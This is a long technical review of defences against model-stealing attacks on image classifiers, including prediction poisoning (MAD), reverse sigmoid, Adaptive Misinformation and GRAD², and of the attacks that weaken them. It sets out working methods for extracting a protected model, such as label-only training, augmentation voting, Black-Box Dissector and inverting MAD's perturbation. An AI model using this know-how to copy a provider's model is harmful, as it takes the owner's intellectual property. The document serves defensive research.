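Label-only training was the attacker's best response. It gave the copy an accuracy of about 70%, nine points below the undefended copy, although the researchers don't say which value of ε this refers to. Discarding the probabilities turns a near-tie of 50.5% against 49.5% back into a clear label, so the near-tie no longer harms training. The copy still learns from wrong labels on images where MAD has changed the top class. A variant called MAD-argmax, which never changes the top class, gave no protection against the same attack, and the copy recovered up to its full original accuracy. The nine-point loss therefore seems to come from wrong labels, which MAD also gives to honest users by the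 same rule.

CIFAR-10 was a favourable choice for this attacker because labels alone are almost as useful there as full probabilities. An attacker who discards the probabilities loses far more on the bird dataset. Orekondy and colleagues repeated the label-only attack on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, but not on the datasets with 100 or more classes.

Changing the copy's architecture tests whether the defence depends on guessing the attacker's network. The surrogate was already a poor match in the standard attack, because it had never been trained, while the copy started from pretrained weights. Replacing VGG16 with ResNet-34 increased a mismatch that had not stopped MAD from working. The result means that the provider doesn't need to know the attacker's architecture. But it also fits the view that the altered targets cause the damage, since they are the same whichever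 network the attacker trains on them.

The optimiser test supports the same conclusion. Adam and Adagrad adjust the step size separately for each parameter, which can speed up slow training. But they minimise the same loss, which is lowest for a copy that reproduces the altered answers. Orekondy and colleagues don't describe tuning the learning rate for either optimiser, and a badly tuned optimiser produces a weak copy even without a defence.

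### Repeating a query that always gets the same answer

The published algorithm should give the same image exactly the same answer every time, so an attacker could not remove the perturbation by averaging the answers to repeated queries. The victim's probabilities depend only on the input. The provider draws the surrogate's random weights once and then keeps them. The corner search compares K angles and takes the largest, and α follows from a formula.

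A provider could still introduce randomness by accident if they forgot to disable dropout after training. VGG16 normally includes dropout, which switches off random units during training, and leaving it on would produce slightly different answers to the same query. The paper does not describe this happening.

As described, the attack with repeated queries could hardly have succeeded, however weak the defence was in other respects. The conclusion is still correct, but it follows from the design, and the experiment adds no evidence for it.

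The test would have been more informative with a control, in which the same attack faced a defence that averaging is known to weaken. If the attack failed to recover accuracy there, the attack itself would be faulty. Orekondy and colleagues could have used their random-noise baseline, or the version of MAD that picks a random corner, provided that it draws a new corner for every query. With ten classes and ε = 0.99, averaging many of that version's answers to a clear image would give the right class about 55% and every other class about 5%. The researchers report no repeated-query test on either defence, but they did run label-only training against random noise and against reverse sigmoid, an older defence that blurs the differences among the lower probabilities.

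The paper also does not specify how many times the attacker repeated each query or whether the repeats counted against the budget of 50,000. An appendix defines the budget as the number of distinct queries, and by that definition repeats do not count. If they did, the attacker would have fewer different images, which alone would make the copy worse. The attacker gains nothing against MAD in either case, but whether repeats count could determine the result of a control with random noise.

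Crops and flips are a fairer test. A cropped photograph is a new input, so the victim's probabilities change a little, the surrogate's gradients change too, and MAD may boost a different class. Suppose the victim returns 50.5% for the right class and 49.5% for a wrong one on each of four crops of the same picture. If the wrong class is different each time, averaging removes the near-tie, leaving 50.5% for the right class and about 12% for each of the four wrong classes. If the wrong class is the same each time, averaging changes nothing.

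Other results in the paper suggest that the wrong class usually stays the same between similar images. If it varied randomly, training on thousands of images would cancel much of the effect, and MAD would do no better than the version with random corners. A stable wrong class would also explain why the defence held up against crops and flips. But without figures for this attack, the number of queries per image or the size of the crops, we can't tell how much the attacker gained, or whether stronger augmentation would have gained more.

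### Attacks that use the formula

All five countermeasures would be the same against almost any perturbation, because none of them uses the details of MAD, which the researchers published in full. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019), which proposes a rival defence, describes prediction poisoning as a method in which the provider returns a weighted average of the true output and a poisoning distribution. In MAD the poisoning distribution is always a single corner, which leaves a recognisable pattern in the answer.

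Unless α has reached its maximum of 1, the probability of the boosted class rises by exactly ε/2, and all the other probabilities shrink by the same factor. In the bird example, finch rose from 0.10 to 0.37, which is half of 0.54. An attacker who knows ε and can tell which class MAD boosted can reverse the change from a single answer:

1. Subtract ε/2 from the boosted class, which takes finch from 0.37 back to 0.10.
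2. Rescale the others so that everything adds up to one, which takes sparrow from 0.49 to 0.70 and wren from 0.14 to 0.20.

The attacker can narrow down which class was boosted because that class must have a probability of at least ε/2. In the example, this rules out wren but leaves sparrow and finch. When ε is above two thirds, at most two classes can qualify.

The calculation is especially useful when MAD has changed the top class. Suppose ε = 0.99 and the victim's clean answer is (0.9, 0.1, 0). If MAD boosts the last class, the provider returns roughly (0.455, 0.051, 0.495). An attacker who trained only on labels would learn the wrong class from this answer. But only the last class reaches 0.495, so the attacker knows which one to reduce and can recover the clean answer. If two classes reach 0.495, the higher one is usually the genuine top class, since MAD doesn't change the top class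 when the victim is nearly certain.

The attacker doesn't need the surrogate's weights for any of this, and can estimate ε from a few photographs that are easy to classify. When the victim's output before perturbation puts almost all the probability on one class, the second-highest probability returned is about ε/2. A provider could make the calculation harder by rounding the probabilities or by varying ε from image to image in a way that only it can reproduce, but the published version does neither.

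Orekondy and colleagues didn't try such an attack, so its effect on the copy's accuracy is unknown. On CIFAR-10, most of the gain would probably come from correcting wrong labels, because the remaining probabilities add little there. On the bird images, the attacker would also recover the information that label-only training discards.

"Prediction Poisoning" also does not report an attack that combined label-only training with crops and flips. The attacker could query the victim with several crops of each picture and keep the most common top class. This vote gives the right label whenever the victim is confident enough on most of the crops, even if MAD has changed the top class for the original picture.

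## Training on labels alone, and augmentation that restores what labels lose

MAD protects a model partly by returning wrong labels, including to some honest users. Other defences change the probabilities but try to leave the top class in place, so the defended model stays as accurate as before. An attacker can get around all of them by discarding the probabilities and training on the labels alone. The copy then loses almost no accuracy on some tasks and a great deal on others, and attackers have found ways to recover part of the loss.

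### Reverse sigmoid

Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, proposed a formula called reverse sigmoid, which lowers high probabilities and raises low ones. For a clean probability yⱼ, the provider returns

ỹⱼ = c [yⱼ − β(s(γ s⁻¹(yⱼ)) − ½)]

The sigmoid function is s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and its inverse s⁻¹(y) = ln(y/(1 − y)) turns a probability back into a raw score. The setting β controls the size of the change, γ controls how quickly the change grows as a probability moves away from one half, and c rescales the list to sum to one.

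For a clear picture of a sparrow, the victim's clean answer might be 0.99 for sparrow, 0.009 for wren and 0.001 for finch. With β = 1 and γ = 0.2, the value of γ that Orekondy and colleagues used for most of their datasets, the expression in square brackets comes to 0.775, 0.228 and 0.300, which rescale to (0.59, 0.18, 0.23). Sparrow still ranks first, but finch now ranks above wren, although its clean probability was one-ninth of wren's. The less certain answer from earlier, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), changes much less, to (0.58, 0.24, 0.18).

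The formula is hard to reverse because two clean probabilities can produce the same altered one. With these settings, a value of 0.27 before rescaling can come from a clean probability of 0.2 or about 0.003. An attacker who tried both options for every class would have up to 2ᴷ combinations to test for each answer.

Reverse sigmoid doesn't always keep the top class. If the victim's highest probability is only 0.4, a class with a clean probability of one in a million can overtake it. In Lee and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, the defended and undefended models gave the same top class on only 85% of images. Accuracy fell only from 75% to 73%, so most of the changed labels were probably wrong already. On the other five datasets the two models agreed at least 99% of the time.

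The defence worked well against an attacker who trained on the altered probabilities. After 19,200 queries, the copy of the CIFAR-10 model agreed with the victim on 40% of test images, compared with 82% without a defence. On MNIST, agreement fell from 93% to 68%.

### MAD-argmax

MAD-argmax, the variant of prediction poisoning that never changes the top class, searches a smaller set of answers than MAD. In the bird example, it can move the answer only towards those that rank sparrow first or tied for first. The corners of that region are certainty about sparrow, a tie between sparrow and one other species, and a three-way tie. With K classes there are 2ᴷ⁻¹ corners, or 512 for ten classes. With 200 classes, a provider could search only a small selection of them.

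With the same untrained surrogate as before, the tie between sparrow and finch gives the largest angle, 69°. The three-way tie produces no push on this surrogate, so it has no direction to compare. At the earlier budget of 0.54, the provider returns (0.565, 0.065, 0.37), which turns the push on the class scores by 46°. MAD turned it by 49° with the same budget, so the restriction reduces the angle only slightly in this example.

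In tests by Orekondy and colleagues, both MAD-argmax and reverse sigmoid reduced the copy's performance by at least 20% on every dataset when the attacker trained on the probabilities as returned. MAD-argmax usually achieved this with smaller changes to the probabilities. Reverse sigmoid tends to make all the classes look about equally likely. At an average L1 distance of 1.0 on MNIST, the entropy of its answers, a measure of uncertainty, was 3.02 bits out of a possible 3.32, compared with 1.79 for MAD-argmax.

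### Why labels remove the whole perturbation

If ỹ and y have the same top class for every image, an attacker who keeps only that class builds the same transfer set as they would from an undefended API that returns only labels. Raising β or ε therefore doesn't affect the copy. Averaging reduces the noise only gradually, whereas keeping only the top class removes it with a single query per image.

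Experiments support this argument. In tests by Orekondy and colleagues, label-only training restored up to the full undefended accuracy of copies against both MAD-argmax and reverse sigmoid. In *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, Kariyappa and Qureshi found that reverse sigmoid was only marginally better than no defence when the attacker trained on labels alone.

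Lee and colleagues expected this, describing label-only training as an attack on any defence that maintains top-class accuracy. They said they aimed to leave the attacker with nothing better. On CIFAR-10 they also tried three attacks that were more elaborate. One added the same formula to the copy, another trained the copy with a squared-error loss, and the third used a small network to estimate the clean answers. The resulting copies agreed with the victim on at most 22% of images, compared with 78% for label-only training.

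A defence of this type can therefore harm the copy no more than withholding the probabilities would. It may still be better for honest users, who get some information about the victim's confidence.

### What an attacker loses without the probabilities

Orekondy and colleagues found that training on labels alone lowered the copy's accuracy by 23.4 points on the bird dataset but by only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10. This gap comes partly from the number of classes. If spread evenly, the attacker's 50,000 labels give 5,000 examples of each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes but only 250 of each of the 200 bird species. A full posterior gives a probability for every species, so each picture helps to train the copy on every class.

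When a classifier is uncertain, a label also omits most of its output. In an example from *Black-Box Dissector* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021), a bird classifier given an ImageNet photograph assigned a probability of 13.6% to Anna's hummingbird and 11.7% to the common yellowthroat. The label "Anna's hummingbird" omits the other 86%, and a slightly different photograph could have produced the label "common yellowthroat" instead.

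The number of classes doesn't fully explain how much a copy loses. Caltech256 has more classes than the bird dataset, yet its copy lost less. Its classes are everyday objects, many of which also appear in ImageNet, so the victim's outputs on the attacker's pictures are probably clearer.

With only two classes, the probabilities matter even less. In the *Model Privacy* paper's toxic-comment test, Wang and colleagues found that an attacker could copy a classifier protected by reverse sigmoid about as efficiently as an undefended one. For two classes and γ below one, the formula moves each probability towards one half without crossing it, so the predicted class stays the same. But Lee and colleagues saw the agreement fall from 84% to 60% on film reviews, which also have two classes. They had searched for settings strong enough to reduce the copy's performance by at least 20%, which may have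 moved the probabilities so close to one half that small errors in the copy changed the class.

Using labels alone is also a bigger disadvantage when queries are scarce. On CIFAR-10, an attacker using probabilities reached 78% agreement with 4,800 queries, while one using labels needed 19,200. On MNIST, 300 pictures with probabilities gave 97% agreement, while 19,200 pictures with labels gave 96%. Lee and colleagues cite this 64-fold difference in the number of pictures as the most that their defence slows an attacker who knows about it.

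Relevant pictures and a pretrained network make up for much of what an attacker loses by getting only labels. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) gave the attacker labels alone and pictures from the victim's own training data. The victim was 97.1% accurate on CIFAR-10. A copy with the same architecture, also pretrained on ImageNet, reached 81.6% after 1,000 queries and 96.5% after 45,000. A smaller network trained from scratch reached 48.1% after 1,000 queries and eventually 90.1%. In their review of 44 earlier papers, every paper that compared labels with probabilities found that probabilities gave better copies.

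### Augmenting the queries and augmenting the training

An attacker can use cropped, mirrored or otherwise altered pictures in two ways, and only one of them costs queries.

If the attacker sends the altered versions to the API, each one uses a query and returns a new answer. Suppose the victim labels ten crops of one bird picture "sparrow" seven times, "wren" twice and "finch" once. Together, these hard labels form a rough soft label. The counts show which species the victim confuses with a sparrow, though they aren't its actual probabilities. At ten crops per picture, 50,000 queries cover only 5,000 different pictures. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes a similar method, the smoothing attack, in which the attacker averages the victim's predictions over several altered versions of each input.

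An attacker can instead alter the pictures only while training the copy, and reuse the victim's answer for the original each time. Lee and colleagues did this in all their attacks, shifting and flipping the pictures differently on each pass. Fifty passes over 20,000 pictures would train the copy on a million variations with only 20,000 queries. This makes the copy less likely to memorise individual pictures, but it provides no new information about the victim, because all fifty variations of a picture labelled "sparrow" keep that label.

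### Black-Box Dissector

*Black-Box Dissector* presents an attack for victims that return only labels. The attack combines both uses of augmentation and makes its extra queries selectively. It covers the part of the picture that led to the first label and queries the victim again. If this hides the hummingbird's most distinctive features, the victim may return "common yellowthroat", and the attacker learns about the second species.

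The attacker can't see which part of the picture the victim relied on, so the attack uses the unfinished copy as a guide. Each round goes as follows:

1. The attacker sends a batch of pictures to the victim and trains the copy on the labels.
2. For each picture, a method called Grad-CAM computes a map of the regions that most raise the copy's score for its top class. It does this by weighting the network's internal feature maps by their effect on that score.
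3. The attacker covers a rectangle of random size and shape with random pixels. The centre is also random, but it is more likely to fall where the map is strong. The attacker repeats this several times and keeps the version to which the copy gives the lowest probability for the original label.
4. From these versions, the attacker sends the victim those on which the copy is most confident of its top class, up to a set number, and trains the copy on the new labels as well.
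5. The attacker takes pictures that the victim has never labelled, covers random parts of each one several times, and averages the copy's predictions. A new copy then trains on these averages together with all the victim's labels.

The fourth step is useful even if the victim's label doesn't change. In that case the copy had been relying on the wrong part of the picture, and training it on both versions with the same label helps correct this. The fifth step, which requires no queries to the victim, is called self-distillation because the copy serves as its own teacher.

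The researchers compared Dissector with Knockoff Nets and with ActiveThief, which uses active learning to select its pictures. Each attack had 30,000 queries, which for Dissector included the partly covered pictures. The pictures came from ImageNet, and the victims returned only labels. In the versions marked "spread", the attacker used k-Center to pick pictures that differed as much as possible from one another.

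| Victim's task | Victim | Knockoff Nets | ActiveThief, spread | Dissector, random pictures | Dissector, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 91.6% | 74.4% | 74.2% | 80.5% | 79.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers, 10 classes) | 96.5% | 84.5% | 80.8% | 91.6% | 90.7% |
| Caltech256 (256 classes) | 78.4% | 55.3% | 58.8% | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| CUB200 (200 classes) | 77.1% | 28.0% | 34.6% | 36.3% | 44.4% |

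Dissector beat both attacks on every task, though another version of ActiveThief came close on SVHN, with 89.9%. The largest gain was on the bird task, where using only labels hurts most, but the best copy there was still almost 33 points less accurate than the victim. The copy that Orekondy and colleagues trained on full probabilities was only about 15 points behind its victim, but it used 50,000 queries and a different architecture.

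On CIFAR-10, the researchers also removed parts of the attack to measure how much each contributed. Without the guided covering of pictures, the copy's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 76.1%, and covering random areas instead gave 77.1%. Removing self-distillation lowered accuracy by only about 1.5 points against an undefended victim, and most of that loss disappeared when they doubled the weight decay, a standard setting that discourages large parameters.

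### Adaptive Misinformation

If a defence changes labels as well as probabilities, an attacker cannot avoid the perturbation by keeping only the labels, but the provider has to avoid giving wrong labels to honest users. Kariyappa and Qureshi's defence, Adaptive Misinformation, is meant to return wrong answers only for unfamiliar inputs, which an attacker without relevant data has to send in large numbers. The victim model is usually less confident about these inputs, so the defence treats a low top probability as a sign that an input is unfamiliar.

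The provider trains a second network, the misinformation model, to give the correct class as little probability as possible. If f is the victim's posterior, g the misinformation model's, and m the victim's top probability, the API returns

ỹ = (1 − α)f + αg, where α = 1/(1 + e^(ν(m − τ)))

The threshold τ determines which inputs count as unfamiliar. With ν = 1000, as in the paper, the defence switches between the victim's answer and the false one almost immediately at τ. At τ = 0.5, an input with a top probability of 0.51 gets essentially the victim's answer, and one with 0.49 gets essentially the false one.

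To make the threshold more reliable, Kariyappa and Qureshi also trained the victim to give every class the same probability on unrelated pictures. On a dataset of 17 kinds of flowers, the defence reduced the Knockoff Nets copy's accuracy to 14.3%, compared with 63.6% under prediction poisoning. The defended model's accuracy was about 91% in both cases. Training on labels alone made the Knockoff Nets copies worse, because the labels themselves were wrong. But the defence harms an honest user with an unusual input more than noise does, because the API is designed to return a wrong answer.

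### Dissector against defences that change labels

The *Black-Box Dissector* experiments included Adaptive Misinformation and prediction poisoning on CIFAR-10. A higher τ or ε means a stronger defence.

| Defence | Defended model | Knockoff Nets | Dissector without self-distillation | Full Dissector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 74.4% | 79.0% | 80.5% |
| Adaptive Misinformation, τ = 0.5 | 91.2% | 74.1% | 78.7% | 80.0% |
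| Adaptive Misinformation, τ = 0.7 | 89.1% | 73.6% | 73.6% | 78.3% |
| Adaptive Misinformation, τ = 0.9 | 85.1% | 55.0% | 61.8% | 74.4% |
| Prediction poisoning, ε = 0.5 | 91.6% | 71.8% | 78.9% | 80.0% |
| Prediction poisoning, ε = 0.8 | 89.5% | 58.0% | 76.5% | 79.2% |

Under prediction poisoning at ε = 0.8, the defended model lost about two points and the Knockoff Nets copy lost more than sixteen, but the Dissector copy lost only about one. Under the strongest setting of Adaptive Misinformation, the Dissector copy and the defended model both lost about six points, which is a poor trade-off for the provider.

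Self-distillation helped much more here than it did without a defence, adding 12.6 points at τ = 0.9. The researchers' explanation is that both defences put wrong labels into the transfer set, and self-distillation keeps the copy from memorising them. A prediction averaged over several partly covered versions of a picture reflects what the copy has learned from many labels, so a few wrong ones have less influence. The guided covering probably helps less here, because hiding part of a picture tends to lower the victim's confidence, which makes a false answer more likely. Much of the attack's resistance to Adaptive Misinformation therefore came from augmentation that needs no queries, so a provider cannot prevent it by charging more or limiting calls.

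The version of Adaptive Misinformation in this test was probably weaker than the original. Kariyappa and Qureshi had trained their CIFAR-10 victim to be unsure about ImageNet pictures, which Dissector uses as queries. The Dissector paper describes only the confidence threshold and the misinformation model, not this training. Its defended model lost 6.4 points of accuracy at the strongest setting, whereas the original paper reports large reductions in the copy's accuracy with a loss of less than half a point for the victim. A victim with this training might have recognised more of Dissector's queries as unfamiliar.

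An attacker could also apply the defence's own rule by keeping only confident answers, which are more likely to come from the real model. Kariyappa and Qureshi accept that this could improve the copy, but point out that the attacker would have to discard most of the answers and send many more queries. They also suggest adjusting the two models so that their confidence levels look the same.

Neither measure helps much against an attacker with relevant pictures, because the victim is confident about those and the API returns the victim's real answers. In the toxic-comment test, Wang and colleagues found that Adaptive Misinformation had a limited effect, especially when the attacker's comments came from the same source as the victim's training data or the attacker made many queries. Relevant images don't have to come from the victim's training data. Oliynyk and colleagues also attacked their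 undefended victim, which had 97.1% accuracy, with pictures from CINIC-10, a more varied dataset with the same ten classes. Training on 45,000 labels produced a copy with 91.4% accuracy.

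## Gradient redirection and attackers who change architecture or optimiser

MAD computes its perturbations on a surrogate, but the provider never sees the network the attacker trains. An attacker might therefore hope to escape the defence by choosing an unusual architecture or optimiser. GRAD² (Gradient Redirection Adversarial Distillation Defense), which Mazeika and colleagues presented in 2022, is a good test case because its stated aim is to push the copy's parameters in a direction the provider chooses.

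### The linear objective

MAD turns each training step away from its clean direction. GRAD² starts from a target direction z, a list with one number for every parameter of the copy, and looks for the valid answer that moves the copy furthest along it:

maximise (Gᵀỹ) · z, subject to ‖ỹ − y‖₁ ≤ ε

As in MAD, each row of G is the direction that makes the copy more confident of one class. The objective can be written as ỹ · v, where v = Gz has one entry per class. Each entry, called the class's value, measures how far that class's direction points along z.

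MAD's objective divides every step by its length, which makes it hard to solve exactly. The GRAD² objective is linear in ỹ, so a simple greedy procedure finds the best answer:

1. Add ε/2 to the class with the highest value, or as much as it takes to reach a probability of 1.
2. Take the same amount away from the class with the lowest value. If that class runs out, continue with the next lowest.

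Suppose the values for the bird from earlier are −0.1 for sparrow, −0.3 for wren and 0.4 for finch. The clean answer is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the budget is again 0.54. Finch gains 0.27, wren loses all of its 0.2, and sparrow loses the remaining 0.07, so the provider returns (0.63, 0, 0.37). This raises the objective from −0.09 to 0.085. MAD's method of shrinking all the other classes in proportion would raise it to only 0.057.

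Sparrow stays well ahead here because most of the probability moved came from wren. If sparrow had the lowest value instead, the answer would be (0.43, 0.2, 0.37). When all the probability comes from the top class, the boosted class overtakes it as soon as ε exceeds the gap between their clean probabilities, so GRAD² changes some labels, as MAD does.

The provider also saves time because it doesn't need to compute the whole matrix G. It runs one backward pass through the surrogate to get Gᵀỹ, multiplies the result by z, and differentiates again with respect to ỹ to get v. Mazeika and colleagues estimate that this adds roughly as much computation as three forward passes, regardless of the number of classes. On the 200 bird species, an answer took 0.42 seconds, compared with 2.66 seconds for MAD.

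### A shared direction and a trained surrogate

The provider could choose z to point against each image's own clean gradient, which is close to what MAD does. But these pushes can cancel out across images. If one image's clean step would raise a parameter and another's would lower it, opposing both pushes the parameter down once and up once.

GRAD² avoids this by using the same z for every image, with every entry equal to 1. A class's value is then the rate at which its log-probability would rise if all the surrogate's parameters increased equally. This direction is not specific to birds or any other task. Because it is the same for every image, the pushes from different images add up, and in the researchers' tests it gave a clearly stronger defence than opposing each gradient separately.

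The surrogate also differs from MAD's. Orekondy and colleagues found that an untrained network worked best, but Mazeika and colleagues train theirs on the attacker's own queries, with the victim's clean answers as targets, and stop after 10 passes over the data. They reason that the queries are all the provider knows about the attacker.

In practice the provider may not know even that much. The experiments assume that the attacker sends all the queries in one batch, so the provider can train the surrogate before answering any of them. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* criticises this assumption and points out that the system serving the model would also need hardware for training. Mazeika and colleagues accept that a live service would have to keep retraining the surrogate.

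Retraining creates two further difficulties. In the GRAD² paper's threat model, attackers' queries look like those of honest users, so the provider would not know which ones to train on. Also, a surrogate that changes over time may boost a different class when the same image is queried again a week later. Repeating queries gains the attacker nothing while the surrogate stays fixed, but could begin to reveal the clean answer if it changes.

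### Results with related and unrelated queries

In the main experiments, the copies had the same architecture as their victims. The researchers trained 40-layer Wide ResNets from scratch for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and fine-tuned pretrained ResNet-50 networks for the bird images. On CIFAR-10, with related ImageNet photographs as queries, GRAD² raised the copy's error from 9% to 16.4% while adding one point to the defended model's error. MAD raised the copy's error to 12.6% with the same one-point increase for the defended model. The GRAD² copy was about nine points less accurate than the defended model.

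GRAD²'s advantage over MAD shrank as the provider accepted more errors. When the provider's error was allowed to rise by five points, the copy's error was 23.4% under GRAD² and 22.6% under MAD. With unrelated queries and the same allowance, MAD did better, with the copy's error at 25.9% against 22.4% under GRAD². GRAD²'s lead was clearer when the limit was on the distance between answers. At an average L1 distance of 0.5, it raised the error of the copy trained on related photographs to 15.5%, compared with 9.5% under MAD.

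Mazeika and colleagues ran each test with two kinds of attacker. One had pictures from ImageNet categories that the researchers picked by hand to overlap with the victim's classes. The other had pictures of different things. The table gives the copy's error with no defence, with GRAD² when it adds one point to the defended model's error, and with GRAD² at an L1 distance of 0.5.

| Victim's task | Attacker's pictures | No defence | GRAD², one point | GRAD², distance 0.5 |
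|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Unrelated (CIFAR-100) | 10.2% | 17.5% | 17.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Related (ImageNet) | 9.0% | 16.4% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Unrelated (CIFAR-10) | 44.5% | 55.2% | 56.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Related (ImageNet) | 35.5% | 43.4% | 44.1% |
| CUB200 | Unrelated (Caltech256) | 41.3% | 57.9% | 58.3% |
| CUB200 | Related (ImageNet) | 40.3% | 54.1% | 55.6% |

Related pictures gave a better copy on all three tasks, with or without the defence. On CIFAR-10 the defence added about the same error for both attackers, but on the other two tasks it added nearly three points less for the attacker with related pictures. On CIFAR-100, the copy trained on related pictures with the defence had a slightly lower error than the copy trained on unrelated pictures without it. An attacker could therefore respond to GRAD² by collecting related pictures, without knowing how the defence works.

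Some of this gain may come from having more images. The related set for CIFAR-100 contained 161,653 images, while all of CIFAR-10 contains 60,000. On the birds, where both attackers had about 30,000 images, related images lowered the undefended copy's error by only one point.

GRAD² depends less on the attacker's choice of images than Adaptive Misinformation does, because Adaptive Misinformation works by recognising unfamiliar inputs. When Adaptive Misinformation added one percentage point to the defended model's error on the bird task, it raised the copy's error to 64.7% if the attacker used unrelated images, but only to 53.8% if the images were related.

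### Why a perturbation might not transfer

The provider ranks the classes by value using the surrogate's gradients, so a perturbation steers the copy as intended only if the classes rank similarly in the copy. A network with another architecture has different parameters, so increasing all of them together is a different change and could favour a different class. If the class with the highest value in the surrogate has a low value in the copy, the altered answer pushes the copy the wrong way along z.

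Mazeika and colleagues measured transfer on the copy itself. For each query, they computed the cosine of the angle between the copy's perturbed step and z, then subtracted the cosine for the clean step. A positive average means that perturbations designed on the surrogate also push the copy towards z. They compared surrogates trained on the attacker's queries with surrogates trained on the victim's training data, stopping the surrogates' training after 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 passes. For each surrogate, they tracked three copies over 50 passes of training.

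Surrogates trained on the attacker's queries transferred better than those trained on the victim's data, and untrained ones transferred very poorly. Surrogates trained for only a few passes transferred best to copies early in their training, while those trained for longer transferred better to copies later in training. Stopping the surrogate's training after 10 passes usually gave the strongest defence, which suggests that the early part of the copy's training matters most. The researchers think that Orekondy and colleagues may have found untrained surrogates best because they trained their other surrogates on the victim's data.

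Besides varying the surrogate's training, the researchers tested another architecture for the copy. They kept the Wide ResNet surrogate and trained a VGG-16 copy on the answers it had produced. The defence worked almost as well as before. MAD had also held up when Orekondy and colleagues changed the copy's architecture. Both papers used only convolutional image classifiers, so neither covers other architectures such as vision transformers.

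As with MAD, the VGG-16 result doesn't show that the steering transferred, because every copy trains on the same altered answers, and these false targets probably cause much of the damage by themselves. When the provider accepted five points of extra error, MAD raised the copy's error almost as much as GRAD² did, even though MAD uses an untrained surrogate, the kind that transferred worst.

Orekondy and colleagues report further evidence on this point from CIFAR-10. At the maximum budget, the average turn fell from 114.7° to 76.5° when MAD used a surrogate instead of the copy's own parameters. At 76.5°, an average step still makes some progress in the clean direction, but the copy's test loss was as high as with the larger angle, probably because at that budget the API assigns all the probability to a wrong class.

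Gradient steering can have an effect of its own if the provider knows the copy's parameters. Mazeika and colleagues used it to insert a watermark. They chose a class for an image that the attacker never sent, and updated z after every training step to point towards that prediction. The finished copy gave the chosen class an abnormally high probability on that image. False targets couldn't have taught it this directly, because the image wasn't in the transfer set. But a provider facing a real attacker doesn't have the copy's parameters at any step of training.

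An experiment that needs little compute could separate the effect of steering from that of false targets. An attacker could take a pretrained network, freeze its features and train only the last layer. The returned probabilities and the copy's probabilities each sum to one, so the gradients on the class scores sum to zero, and so do the resulting changes to the last layer's weights. The copy therefore cannot move along the all-ones direction, whatever the provider returns. If GRAD² still harmed it as much as a fully trained copy, the false targets would have to be the cause. The GRAD² experiments don't include this case.

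GRAD² had a smaller effect in an outside test, reported in *Efficient Defense*. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-34 copy of a ResNet-18 victim had an error of 18.0% without a defence and 21.6% with GRAD², which added one percentage point to the victim's own error at an L1 distance of at most 0.9. MAD did equally well. GRAD² did better than MAD on birds, where the copy's error was 82.0% against 77.1%, but worse on traffic signs, where it was 11.2% against 14.8%.

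The attacker in the CIFAR-10 test used images from CIFAR-100, the same combination that had given 10.2% and 17.5% in the original paper. The two experiments used different architectures and learning rates, so the smaller effect can't be attributed to poor transfer alone. *Efficient Defense*, which proposes a rival method, treats CIFAR-100 images as related to CIFAR-10 because both datasets come from the same larger collection, while Mazeika and colleagues treat them as unrelated because the classes differ.

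### Adam and the size of each step

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient, so a perturbation that turns the gradient by 30° turns the step by 30° too. Adam, which scales each parameter's change separately, keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Both averages start at zero, and Adam corrects for this, so after one gradient g with learning rate η the change to each parameter is

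−η g / (|g| + 10⁻⁸)

*MineGrad* (2026), a paper on reconstructing private training text from model updates, uses the same property to extend its attack to Adam. Adam's first step changes each parameter by η or −η unless g is almost exactly zero, so the step depends only on the signs of the gradient.

Switching from SGD to Adam can remove the effect of a perturbation completely. Suppose a copy has two parameters, the clean gradient is (1, 1) and the poisoned one is (1, 0.1). The angle between them is about 39°, and an SGD step on the poisoned gradient hardly changes the second parameter. Both gradients have the same signs, so Adam's first step is identical with and without the defence.

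Adam can also make the effect of a small perturbation worse. If the clean gradient is (1, 0.2) and the poisoned one is (1, −0.2), the angle between them is only about 23°. But the second component has changed sign, so the two Adam steps are at right angles. The attacker's copy moves as far in the wrong direction on the second parameter as it does in the right direction on the first.

Adam's later steps depend on the history of gradients. If the defence consistently shrinks a parameter's gradient, Adam still takes full-sized steps, because its two averages shrink together. If the defence consistently reverses the gradient's sign, Adam takes full-sized steps in the wrong direction. If the sign keeps changing, the positive and negative gradients mostly cancel in the first average but not in the second, so the steps become small.

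Adam also breaks the guarantee behind the greedy procedure. To steer an Adam attacker on the first step, a provider would have to maximise sign(Gᵀỹ) · z, which isn't linear in ỹ. For the all-ones target, this is the number of parameters with a positive push minus the number with a negative one. GRAD² instead maximises the sum of the pushes, which could be high because of very large pushes on a few parameters. Adam would shrink these to the same size as the others.

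Mazeika and colleagues trained all their networks with SGD and didn't report a test with Adam. Adam didn't help an attacker against MAD, but GRAD² adds coordinated perturbations, which may interact with Adam differently. *BODAME* (2021), another defence against model stealing, explicitly derives its perturbations for attackers who use SGD or kernel models.

### Longer training, momentum and other losses

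The GRAD² copies trained for 50 passes over the data. As with MAD, longer training should help the attacker if the harm comes from misdirected steps, whereas stopping early should help if it comes from false targets. An attacker with a few hundred correctly labelled pictures could measure the copy's accuracy after every pass and keep the best version. The GRAD² paper doesn't report this test, but a plot of copy accuracy during training would help to distinguish the two explanations.

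Momentum replaces the current gradient with a weighted average over recent steps. The GRAD² experiments set momentum to 0.9, which averages over roughly the last 10 steps, while 0.99 would average over roughly 100. Higher momentum should weaken perturbations that point in different directions from batch to batch. It may have little effect against GRAD², because GRAD²'s perturbations all push the gradient in the same direction and so don't cancel out when averaged. Other momentum settings are untested against GRAD².

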